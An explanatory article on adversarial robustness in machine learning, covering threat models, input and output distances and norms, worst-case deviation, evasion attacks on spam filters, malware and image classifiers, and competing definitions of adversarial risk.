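# Adversarial robustness and its threat model: input and output distances, tolerances, and the search for the worst case

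## Background: classifiers, distances and the discovery of adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its output nearly the same when someone deliberately changes its input within stated limits. The usual illustration is an image classifier, a program that labels what a photograph shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered correctly labelled photographs so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference, and the classifier then labelled all of them "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, still describes AI systems as open to attacks that cause "spectacular failures".

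A claim that a model is robust depends on four choices. The input distance, d_X, measures how far a changed input lies from the original, and the input tolerance, ε, is the largest such distance the adversary may use. The output distance, d_Y, measures how far the output has moved, and the output tolerance, δ, is the largest movement that still counts as acceptable.

### Models, scores and gradients

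A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input is a list of numbers. For example, a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. Much of the early work used images in this format from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An email can also be represented as a list, with one entry for each word in a vocabulary to record whether the word occurs.

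A classifier is a model that chooses among a fixed set of labels, or classes. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. If the scores for a picture are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the prediction is cat. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which here gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. People usually read these numbers as probabilities. A small change to the picture changes the scores a little, but the predicted class changes only when a different class's score becomes the highest. With only two classes, a single score g(x) is enough, and the label depends on whether g(x) is above or below a threshold.

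A loss function compares the scores with a label and returns one number, which is small when that label's score is well above the others. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability. In the example, the loss is 0.42 if the label is cat and 2.32 if it is fox.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that fix how it computes its scores, to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. It uses the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter, that give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter rises. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and take the slopes with respect to the input instead, which gives a gradient with one entry per pixel. If a pixel's entry is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by brightening pixels with positive entries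 and darkening those with negative entries, and the pixels whose entries are largest in magnitude matter most. The slopes are accurate only near the current input, so an attacker usually takes a small step, computes the gradient again and takes another.

### Norms and balls

Limiting a change to an input requires measuring it. If r is the list of changes to an input x, the new input is x + r. A norm reduces r to one number, and four norms are used throughout the field. The table shows the value of each for two changes to a four-pixel image.

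| Norm | How to compute it | r = (3, 0, −4, 0) | r = (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the entries that are not zero | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | add up the absolute values | 7 | 8 |
| L2 | square the entries, add them, take the square root | 5 | 4 |
| L∞ | take the largest absolute value | 4 | 2 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every entry leaves it unchanged, but it is usually called one. The second change is larger than the first by L0 and L1, but smaller by L2 and L∞. Whether a change counts as small therefore depends on the norm, and people disagree about whether any of the four tracks what a person would notice.

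The choice of distance also affects what an attack looks like. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns*, an overview of the field's first decade, that L2 and L∞ limits on images lead to faint changes in all the pixels, while an L1 limit leads to strong changes in a few, like grains of salt and pepper. For strings of zeros and ones, L0 is the number of flipped positions, also called the Hamming distance.

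The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most ε. For an image with two pixels, the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond. The differences between these balls grow with the number of pixels. In an image with 784 pixels, changing every pixel by ε stays inside the L∞ ball of radius ε, but the change has an L2 size of 28ε, because the square root of 784 is 28. The same ε therefore allows changes of very different sizes under different norms.

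### Average-case and worst-case error

A classifier's ordinary error is the share of inputs it gets wrong when they are drawn at random from their usual source. We can estimate it by testing a few thousand inputs. Worst-case error is the share of inputs that the classifier can get wrong once an adversary may move each one anywhere within its ball, so a single misclassified point in the ball counts as a failure.

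Random sampling is a poor way to measure worst-case performance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a tester can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an adversary who searches for the failure may well find it.

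The gap between average and worst-case error depends partly on geometry. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. They proved that for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these strings, an adversary who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50%. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 bits, or just over 1% of the string. In so many dimensions, a set containing 1% of all strings has so many close neighbours that about half of all strings lie within 117 flips of a misclassified one. The theorem does not cover photographs, which are far from uniformly random, but it shows that a low average error alone guarantees very little about the worst case.

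### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were attacking classifiers before researchers had a theory of such attacks. They misspelt words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli trace the research field to *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), which models the contest between spammer and filter as a game. The filter weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its total weight passes a threshold. Each alteration has a cost, and the spammer looks for the cheapest set that brings the total under the threshold. If that set costs more than the message would earn, the spammer doesn't alter the message.

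Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped that assumption. They trained two filters on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. A spammer who got no feedback could still get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 or fewer words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. A spammer who could send test messages needed 30 words to do the same. Adding random dictionary words hurt the spammer, because so much spam already contained them.

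Both filters were linear, meaning each word adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the rest of the message. Some researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. As Biggio and Roli recount, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure did not show whether the detector would resist an attack designed for it.

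Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built such an attack out of the gradient. They start from a malicious file x⁰ and solve this problem:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where g is the detector's score for "malicious" and d_max plays the part of ε. Merely crossing the threshold would be enough to evade the detector, but a defender could undo that by shifting the threshold a little, so they push the score as low as the limit allows. The procedure steps downhill along the gradient and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the point back to the region's edge. In the PDF experiment each input entry counts the occurrences of one keyword. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the search allowed only additions, and d (the L1 distance) counted them.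 With 5 to 10 additions a linear detector missed almost every malicious file.

Neural networks were just as vulnerable in the same test, but at first they looked much sturdier because the search often got stuck. Around many malicious files the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient gave the search no useful direction and it stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, it started moving again and evasion became far more frequent. A failed attack can mean a poor search as easily as a robust model, so anyone who measures robustness by attacking still risks overestimating it.

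Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject from another side. By Biggio and Roli's account they wanted to see what image networks had learned, and so looked for the smallest change that would turn an image into a member of another class, expecting visible alterations to the object or its background. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, their problem was:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

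Solving this exactly is hard. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched for a weight at which the network returned l. This method worked for every sample they tried, on every network. For one of their digit classifiers, which had two hidden layers of 200 units each, an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel (the L2 size of the change divided by 28, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3, almost five times the adversarial distortion, caused a 4.3% error rate.

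A linear digit classifier in the same experiments also failed, at a distortion of 0.062, so depth was not the cause. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), linear classifiers share this weakness, though people often took it for a flaw of deep networks.

In the two papers of 2013, Biggio and colleagues limit how far the input may move and maximise the effect on the output, while Szegedy and colleagues fix the effect and minimise the movement. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will change the input as much as the limit allows. The definition of an adversarial example as the input in a neighbourhood that moves the output most follows the approach of Biggio and colleagues.

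### The threat model

In computer security, a system is secure only against a stated attacker, whom the threat model describes. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), written for people who draft web standards, treats threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. RFC 3552, an older internet standard quoted in a mailing-list message titled *definitions?* (2019), defines a threat model more narrowly, as the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have against a resource. For example, the attacker model that the OpenID Foundation (2025) published for its FAPI 2.0 login and authorisation standard lists security goals and then sets out what attackers can do. One of the goals is that no attacker can force a user to be logged in under the attacker's identity.

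Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, brought this way of thinking to classifiers in general and described the adversary by goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues used the same three headings in 2019 for a narrower purpose, testing proposed defences, most of which had been broken soon after publication. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, breaking it with a larger change does not refute the claim. They want a threat model even where there is no attacker, for instance when engineers use the worst case to bound the effect of unforeseen randomness on a system.

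The adversary's goal defines what counts as success. An adversary may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Carlini and colleagues call the second case a targeted attack. A malware writer, for example, gains only if the detector labels the malware harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious. In the formal core of the threat model, d_Y and δ express the goal.

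The adversary's capability covers what they may change and by how much, which d_X and ε specify, and when they may change it. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data to spoil the model before anyone uses it, or to plant a hidden trigger in it. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example in which a model with such a trigger classifies a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Changing the inputs of a finished model is called evasion, or a test-time attack. Adversarial robustness at an input is a property of a finished model, so it doesn't cover poisoning.

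The adversary's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box access. With white-box access, the adversary knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the adversary sees no internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which may include scores or only the label. Lowd and Meek's test messages are an early example of label-only access. Their procedure starts with a legitimate message and swaps in words from a spam message one at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is barely on the spam side, so adding a dictionary word and sending it again shows whether the filter counts that word as good.

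A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker 100 sample files labeled by the target detector, and attacks built on the substitute worked almost as well as attacks built with full knowledge of the target. Such attacks work on the target because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Of the images that Szegedy and colleagues made to fool a network with 200 units per layer, 20.3% also fooled one with 100 units per layer.

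Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access when testing a defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands an adversary with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as new random numbers drawn for each input, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot extract it. For a fixed model, the adversary's knowledge changes only how hard an adversarial example is to find. Whether the ball contains one depends on the model, the two distances and the two tolerances.

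## The definition: the input that moves the output most

Take a model f, an input x, the two distances and the two tolerances. The adversary looks for the permitted input whose output lies farthest from f(x):

x* maximises d_Y(f(x'), f(x)) over all x' with d_X(x', x) ≤ ε.

The output distance at x* is the worst-case deviation, D(ε). The model is robust at x if D(ε) ≤ δ. This definition compares the output at x* with f(x), the model's own output on the unchanged input, though many papers compare it with the true label. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, uses nearly the same terms to describe attacks on models that predict quantities: the attacker seeks a change of preset size that makes the output "maximally deviate from a reference output".

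Even a robust model has a worst input x* in the neighbourhood. For example, if f returns the same output everywhere, all permitted inputs tie for worst, with a deviation of zero. Finding x* is therefore not evidence of a fault, and x* is an adversarial example only if its deviation exceeds δ. Any input whose deviation exceeds δ shows that the model is not robust, even if another input has a larger deviation.

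The maximum exists if the neighbourhood is closed and bounded and the deviation changes continuously with x'. L1, L2 and L∞ balls meet the first condition, and the scores of ordinary neural networks meet the second. Labels jump at a decision boundary, but the maximum still exists if d_Y is 0 for the same label and 1 for a different one, because the deviation then has only two possible values. It also exists for digital images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, because the number of candidates is finite.

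The problem can still lack a maximum if the constraints are chosen carelessly. If f(x) = x for a single number x, and the adversary must change x by less than ε, the deviation can get arbitrarily close to ε but never reach it. An L0 limit of 1 lets the adversary change one entry of x by any amount, so the output of a linear model has no upper limit unless another rule, such as a brightness range from 0 to 1, bounds that entry.

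### A linear model

Let f(x) = w·x with w = (3, −1, 2), so that f multiplies the three entries of x by 3, −1 and 2 and adds the results. Let d_Y be the absolute difference between two outputs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. A change r moves the output by

f(x + r) − f(x) = w·r = 3r₁ − r₂ + 2r₃.

The original input cancels, so the worst-case deviation is the same at every x, and the adversary only has to make w·r as large as possible within the limit on the norm of r.

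Under L∞, each entry may move by 0.1 regardless of the others. The adversary moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign and gains 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. Under L1, the entries share a total budget of 0.1. The adversary uses all of it on the first entry, which has the largest weight, and gains 0.3. Under L2, w·r is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when r points in the same direction as w. Since ‖w‖₂ = √14 ≈ 3.742, the gain is about 0.374.

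| Norm that limits r | Maximiser r | Most that a change of size 1 can do | Worst-case deviation at ε = 0.1 | Smallest ε that reaches δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.083 |
| L2 | (0.080, −0.027, 0.053) | 3.742 | 0.374 | 0.134 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.167 |

Reversing every sign in r gives a second maximiser in each row. With δ = 0.5, the same model with the same ε fails under L∞ but is robust under the other two norms.

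The middle column of the table holds the dual norm of w:

‖w‖* = max |w·u| over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

Because the model is linear, an input change of size ε can move the output exactly ε times as far as a change of size 1. So D(ε) = ε‖w‖*, and the smallest ε at which D(ε) reaches δ is δ/‖w‖*. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, note that L2 is its own dual and that L1 is the dual of L∞. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) covers every pair of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so if the input change is limited in the L1 norm, the weights are measured in the L∞ norm. If we measure the error against a true value y instead of f(x), the worst case is the error on the unchanged input plus the largest change in output, or |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*.

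*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives a general formula for the maximiser in terms of a subgradient of the dual norm at w. A subgradient is a slope that is still defined where the norm has a kink. At a kink there are several subgradients, and so several maximisers. For example, with w = (3, −3, 2) under L1, the adversary can split the budget between the first two entries in any proportion.

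The gap between the norms widens as inputs get longer. If all 784 weights of a linear digit classifier have the same magnitude m, the worst-case deviation is 784εm under L∞, 28εm under L2 and εm under L1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses the L∞ case to argue that many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Its example is logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. The probability always rises with the score, so the same formula gives the worst input exactly. One such classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the adversary could change every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

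The choice of norm can change which of two models is more robust. A linear model with weights (1, 1) has a dual norm of 2 under an L∞ limit and 1 under an L1 limit. A linear model with weights (1.5, 0) has a dual norm of 1.5 under both, so the first model is less robust than the second under L∞ but more robust under L1.

### Three forms of one problem

The last two columns of the table answer different questions about the same model. One gives the damage that a fixed ε permits, and the other gives the smallest change that does a fixed amount of damage. Together with a plain yes-or-no question, they make up the forms in which researchers pose the problem:

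- Maximise the deviation at a fixed ε. The answer is D(ε).
- Minimise the distance at a fixed δ. The answer is the robustness radius, the input distance beyond which the deviation can exceed δ.
- Decide, at a fixed ε and δ, whether any permitted input has a deviation above δ.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents the maximising and minimising forms together for classifiers. It defines failure as some wrong class scoring at least as high as the right one.

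All three questions can be answered from the curve of D(ε) against ε. The curve starts at zero and never falls, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. The maximum deviation is the curve's height at ε, and the minimum distance is the point on the horizontal axis where the curve rises above δ. The model fails if the point (ε, δ) lies below the curve. For the linear model under L∞, the curve is a straight line with slope 6. Its height at ε = 0.1 is 0.6, so the point (0.1, 0.5) lies below it and the model fails. At ε of about 0.083, the deviation equals δ, which the definition still counts as robust, but any larger ε breaks the model. If the output is just a label, the curve is a single step from 0 to 1, at the distance of the nearest input with a different label.

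An exact method for solving one form can therefore solve the others if we apply it repeatedly. For example, if we can answer the yes-or-no question for any ε and the radius lies between 0 and 1, we can test ε = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers narrow the radius to an interval shorter than 0.001. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of binary search, run separately for each test image, when an attack works only at a fixed ε.

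### Admissibility, distance and target behaviour

The neighbourhood has so far been a plain ball, but real adversaries face other restrictions too. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, provide for them separately. Their starting point is formal verification, the part of computer science that proves that systems meet a specification. The model is the system, the adversary is its environment, and robustness is the specification. The model fails at x if some input x* satisfies three constraints:

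1. Admissibility: x* belongs to a given set of allowed inputs.
2. Distance: x* lies within α of x.
3. Target behaviour: x* changes the model's behaviour in the way the adversary wants, by at least β.

Here α corresponds to ε and β to δ, except that a change of exactly β already counts as a failure. As stated, this is the yes-or-no form. Minimizing α or maximizing β, while keeping the other constraints, gives one of the other two forms.

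Dreossi and colleagues recast a range of earlier attacks in this way, including one by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Mądry and colleagues begin with a set S of allowed changes, and the adversary picks the change with the highest loss:

max L(θ, x + r, y) over all r in S,

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the true label. They then train the model by choosing the θ that makes the average of this maximum as small as possible. The attraction is that a small worst-case loss is a guarantee against every allowed change, including changes that no known attack would try.

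| | Szegedy and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1 | x + r may be any list of numbers |
| Distance | the L2 size of r is at most α | r belongs to S, for example an L∞ ball |
| Target behaviour | f(x + r) is the chosen wrong label | the loss is at least β |
| What the adversary optimises | the smallest α | the largest β |

Whether a model is robust can depend on which inputs are admissible. Take the linear model again under L∞, at x = (1, 0.5, 0), and require every entry to stay between 0 and 1. The first entry is already at its upper limit, so the adversary can't increase it to raise the output, and changing the other two entries raises the output by at most 0.3. The third entry is already at 0, so the adversary can't decrease it to lower the output, and changing the other two lowers the output by at most 0.4. The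 worst-case deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes the model robust at this input for δ = 0.5. The PDF attack of Biggio and colleagues also had an admissibility constraint, since it could add keywords but not remove them.

The framework also covers attacks that must work on more than one version of an input. Dreossi and colleagues include an attack by Athalye and colleagues in which the altered image must keep fooling the model under random transformations such as rotation. The constraint limits the average distance between the transformed original and the transformed altered image, and the target behaviour is also averaged over the transformations.

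Moving between the forms is safe only if both use the same measure of damage, and loss and label are different measures. Suppose there are ten classes. At one permitted input, the right label gets a probability of 0.14 and every other label gets less, so the prediction is right although the loss is 1.97. At another, the right label gets 0.47 and a wrong one gets 0.50, so the prediction is wrong although the loss is 0.76. An adversary who maximises the loss chooses the first input over the second and misses the failure. Maximising the margin that Liang and colleagues describe, the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, avoids this problem. If the maximum is below zero, no permitted input changes the prediction, and if it is above zero, the input that reaches it is misclassified. A worst-case loss below 0.69 still guarantees a correct prediction at every permitted input, because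 the right label then always has a probability above one half.

### Scores for a whole test set

All of this concerns a single input. To grade a model, researchers combine the results for many inputs, and they usually count an input as a failure if the prediction differs from the true label. Robust accuracy at ε is one minus the worst-case error, or the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, writes it as a probability over random inputs X with true labels Y:

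robust accuracy at ε = P(f(x') = Y for all x' with d_X(x', X) ≤ ε).

At ε = 0, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The mean distance to failure uses the minimising form instead. It is the distance from each test input to the nearest input that the model labels wrongly, averaged over all test inputs. An input that the model already gets wrong has distance zero.

Suppose the distances for five test images are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.03 and 40% at ε = 0.1, and the mean distance is 0.098. The mean distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε. A single image with an unusually large distance can raise the mean a great deal, so it helps to look at the median as well (0.05 here). Carlini and colleagues accept either the mean or the median, and point out that one run of an attack that minimises distance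 gives the whole curve, because the images then only need to be sorted by distance.

In an example that Dohmatob takes from Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier's robust accuracy falls far below its ordinary accuracy. The label is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.04 times the label. Each feature is almost useless on its own, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that takes the sign of the average is right 99.997% of the time. An adversary can then shift every feature by 0.08, which is small compared with the noise in each one. This moves the average by 0.08 too, from about 0.04 on the correct side of zero to about 0.04 on the wrong side, and robust accuracy is 0.003%. The data also contain one feature that equals the label 70% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A classifier that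 uses only this feature has an accuracy of 70%, and the same adversary cannot lower it, because a shift of 0.08 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1.

Which of these two classifiers is better depends on ε, and the same is true of real models. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked several published classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, under L∞ limits. One classifier had been trained on attacked images, which is called adversarial training, and another had been trained to minimise a computed bound on its worst-case loss. At ε = 1/255, the attacks fooled the first on 38% of the images and the second on 43%. The order reversed at ε = 4/255, where the rates were 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 they were 92% and 73%. The true error rates may be higher, since a better attack might find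 more failures. All three tolerances are within the range that papers normally use, yet 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed gave results for only one tolerance.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, had already proposed publishing the full curve of error against ε instead of a single score. Liang and colleagues reach a similar view through optimisation and prefer the radius of each input, because robust accuracy at one ε does not distinguish inputs that barely pass from those that pass easily. Risse and colleagues note that the curve for a two-class linear classifier has the same shape under every Lp norm. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is again the dual norm of w and b is a constant that the classifier adds to its score, so changing the norm only stretches or shrinks the ε axis. For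 nonlinear classifiers, the shape can change with the norm.

A model with a longer mean distance can still be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Szegedy and colleagues compared three linear digit classifiers that differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. As the penalty grew, the average distortion needed to fool them on every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, while their ordinary test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. Shrinking all the weights and the constant b by the same factor would not move the boundary, so the penalty must have changed their relative sizes.

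### Robustness as stability under intervention

Researchers also speak of robustness to new hospitals, to changes in the training data and to much else. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition meant to cover all these uses: robustness is the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The target is the thing that should stay put, and the modifier is the thing that changes. A domain specifies which changes count, and a tolerance specifies how far the target may move. In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

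d_T(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α_T for every m in the domain,

where do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, and α_T is the tolerance.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition becomes the definition of adversarial robustness at an input when the target is the model's output and the modifier is its input. Then d_T is d_Y, α_T is δ, and the domain is the neighbourhood. Their definition does not require an input distance, because any set of changes can serve as a domain, and d_X and ε are just one way to describe such a set.

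Freiesleben and Grote themselves classify adversarial robustness differently. Their target is the model's performance in use, and their modifier is the distribution of its inputs in use, which an adversary shifts. The tolerance is then the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. For the five test images above, an adversary with ε = 0.1 lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%. Oddly, a classifier that is always wrong is perfectly robust by this definition, since its accuracy cannot drop. They accept that robustness is relative to the model's initial state, and they consider it worth analysing only in models that already perform well under ordinary conditions. A model that gives the same output for every input is likewise perfectly robust under the definition at a single input. Robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions.

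Freiesleben and Grote also insist that robustness is a causal concept. For a fixed model, causal language seems to add nothing, since the output is a function of the input and intervening on the input just means computing f(x'). They reply that a causal description is still possible in such cases, though they admit it is more elaborate than necessary. Causal language is more useful when a change has side effects. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to treat first, and people who distrust algorithms start to avoid the hospital, which changes the data the model receives.

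Like the adversarial definition, this one is based on the worst case. An estimate of uncertainty, by contrast, weights each case by its probability, so it can be low even when a rare case would be disastrous.

The minimising form carries over to other modifiers. *Robustness quantification* (2025) applies it to classifiers that learn a probability distribution over features and labels. The input stays fixed, while a share ε of the distribution may be replaced by any other distribution. The score for a prediction is the smallest ε at which the prediction is no longer robust. A high score means that large errors in the learned probabilities would not change the prediction, but a small change to the input still might.

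## What the new output is compared with

The output distance d_Y measures how far f(x') lies from a reference output. So far the reference has been either f(x) or, in robust accuracy, the true label of x. For a classifier there is a third option, because x' has a true label too. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare f(x') with:

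- Prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x). The model changes its answer, whether or not the old answer was right.
- Corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x). Here x' is a damaged copy of x, and the model should still recover the label of x.
- Error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'). The model is wrong about x' itself. The error region is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and the adversary tries to push x into it.

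Under each notion, the risk at ε is the probability that a random input has such an x' in its neighbourhood. Robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region risk the exact-in-the-ball risk, and the corrupted-instance risk the constant-in-the-ball risk. The second name makes sense because the ball contains x, so if f(x') = c(x) throughout the ball, the model is right at x and gives the same answer everywhere around it. A corrupted-instance failure therefore means that the model is wrong at x or changes its answer nearby. So the corrupted-instance risk is at least the prediction-change risk, and at most that risk plus the ordinary error.

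The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, initial correctness, is that the model labels the original input correctly, so f(x) = c(x). This makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent. The second, truth proximity, is that no permitted change alters the correct label, so c(x') = c(x) for every permitted x'. This makes corrupted instance and error region equivalent. Both assumptions hold if, for example, a model labels a photograph correctly and the permitted changes are too faint for a person to see.

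### Cases where the notions disagree

Suppose a model labels a handwritten 7, x, as a 1 and gives the same label to every other input in the ball around x. There is no adversarial example under prediction change, because the label never changes. Under the other two notions, x itself is an adversarial example at distance zero, because its label is already wrong.

Suppose the model mislabels x but correctly labels a neighbour as a 7. The prediction-change criterion counts this correct answer as the failure. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) ask whether x should then count as the adversarial point relative to its neighbour. Their definition avoids the question by requiring the model to be right at x.

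Computing time gives little reason to prefer one of these two notions over the other. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) compares checking that every point in a ball gets one named label with checking that all the points get the same label, whichever it is. For networks that may use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, a fast method for either check yields a fast method for the other.

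Prediction change and corrupted instance can both misjudge a model near a true class boundary. Suppose a fever is a temperature of at least 38.0 °C, ε is 0.1 °C, and a patient's temperature is 37.95 °C. A model that applies the rule exactly outputs "no fever" at 37.95 and "fever" at 38.02. Both outputs are correct, but prediction change and corrupted instance count the one at 38.02 as a failure. Another model outputs "fever" only from 38.2 upwards. It passes both tests because it outputs "no fever" across the whole allowed range, 37.85 to 38.05, and that is correct for the patient. But it is wrong at 38.02, so it fails under the error-region notion. The same problem arises with images whose true class changes within the allowed radius.

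Parity functions are an extreme case, since every input lies beside a boundary. The label of a string of bits is 1 if a chosen set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that even the perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 as soon as the adversary may flip one bit. It is instructive to compare it with a classifier that always answers 0. For uniformly random strings and one flip, the risks are:

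| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The useless classifier beats the perfect one under two of the three notions. This is why Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region notion. They want the adversary's power to come from making the model disagree with the truth.

The notions can also give different results for a classifier learned by an ordinary algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of 100 bits with a rule that gives the label 1 only if certain bits are all ones. Their learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be ones, and drops a bit whenever that bit is 0 in a training example with label 1. If the true rule uses 20 bits, only about one random string in a million has the label 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never include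 one, so the algorithm drops nothing.

The learned classifier is nearly always right, because nearly every string has the label 0. To make it output 1, an adversary must turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips for a typical string. Its robustness is therefore about 50 under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But setting the 20 relevant bits to 1 takes only about 10 flips. The true label is then 1 while the classifier still outputs 0, so its error-region robustness is about 10.

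### The price of the error-region notion

A tester using the error-region notion needs the true label of x', which no data set contains. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call the notion "typically not measurable" for this reason and work with corrupted instances, which require only the label given for x. Prediction change requires no labels. Gourdeau and colleagues add that the constant-in-the-ball risk still makes sense when no fixed rule c determines the labels.

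Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining robustness is a separate question from estimating it. A tester who cannot determine c(x') may use one of the other notions as an approximation. This seems right, but the approximation is only as accurate as the assumption of truth proximity. In the example with 20 relevant bits, the approximation overstates robustness fivefold.

The missing labels are a problem for learning as well as testing. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every string in the data are equal, so no amount of data reveals whether the true label is the first bit or the second. If the adversary flips the first bit, the two candidate rules disagree about the new string, so any classifier contradicts one of them. Its error-region risks under the two rules add up to at least 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Yet a classifier that copies either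 bit makes no mistakes on unaltered data. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to show that, with random examples alone, no algorithm can efficiently learn any non-trivial class of rules for all input distributions against an adversary who flips a single bit.

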